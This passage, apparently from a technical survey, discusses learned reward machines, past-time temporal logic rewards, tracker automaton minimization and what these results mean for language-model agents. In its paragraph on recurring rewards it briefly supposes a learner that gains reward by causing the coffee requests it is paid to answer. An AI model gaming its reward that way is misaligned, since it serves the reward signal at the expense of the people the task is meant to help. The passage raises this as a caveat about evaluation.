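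The guarantee depends on signs that are never misleading, and someone has to know these signs in advance. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It uses the same kind of network as *DeepDFA* but learns the automaton's transitions and rewards along with the propositions, from pictures and rewards alone. On the grid tasks, with five runs per setting, the method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, and the gap was widest for tasks with forbidden items. Allowing the automaton 30 states instead of 5 made little difference.

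They did, however, give the learner the correct number of propositions, an assumption they call unrealistic. They also compared rewards, which does not establish that the learned automaton is the one that defines the task. For a designer who wants to read and check the rule, learning the right automaton matters more than the reward achieved.

### How much of this applies to past-time formulas

These experiments used tasks defined by automata or by formulas with future operators. Camacho et al. and Umili et al. say their methods are compatible with past-time logic, but they do not use it in their experiments.

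For most purposes, it hardly matters whether the reward is defined by a past or a future formula, because the learner observes the tracker's state and the reward, not the formula. If a past formula and a future formula lead to the same automaton and give rewards at the same steps, the learner cannot distinguish them, and the results on shaping and replay apply to both.

Trackers can differ in size, though. With the simple construction's oversized tracker for a ten-step deadline, a learner that replays each step for every tracker state would do almost a hundred times as much work as necessary. A learner that doesn't replay would have to gain experience separately in many equivalent states. The automaton is therefore worth minimizing before training, although this often matters little for planners that can ignore irrelevant variables.

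Past-time rewards also differ in that they often recur, whereas most of the tasks above are single achievements, such as parking a car or passing every course. The coffee robot, for example, can earn a reward for each new request. Success at a single achievement is weak evidence of whether a learner will keep answering requests promptly over a long run, or whether it will find a way to cause requests itself.

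The learners were tables or fairly small neural networks in grids, simulated vehicles and similar settings, and none was a language model. A language-model agent often already has the record of its run in its input, so it may have less need for the tracker as a memory. But a reward that arrives only when a long task is complete would still be sparse, and a program would still have to decide correctly from the agent's messages and actions which propositions are true.
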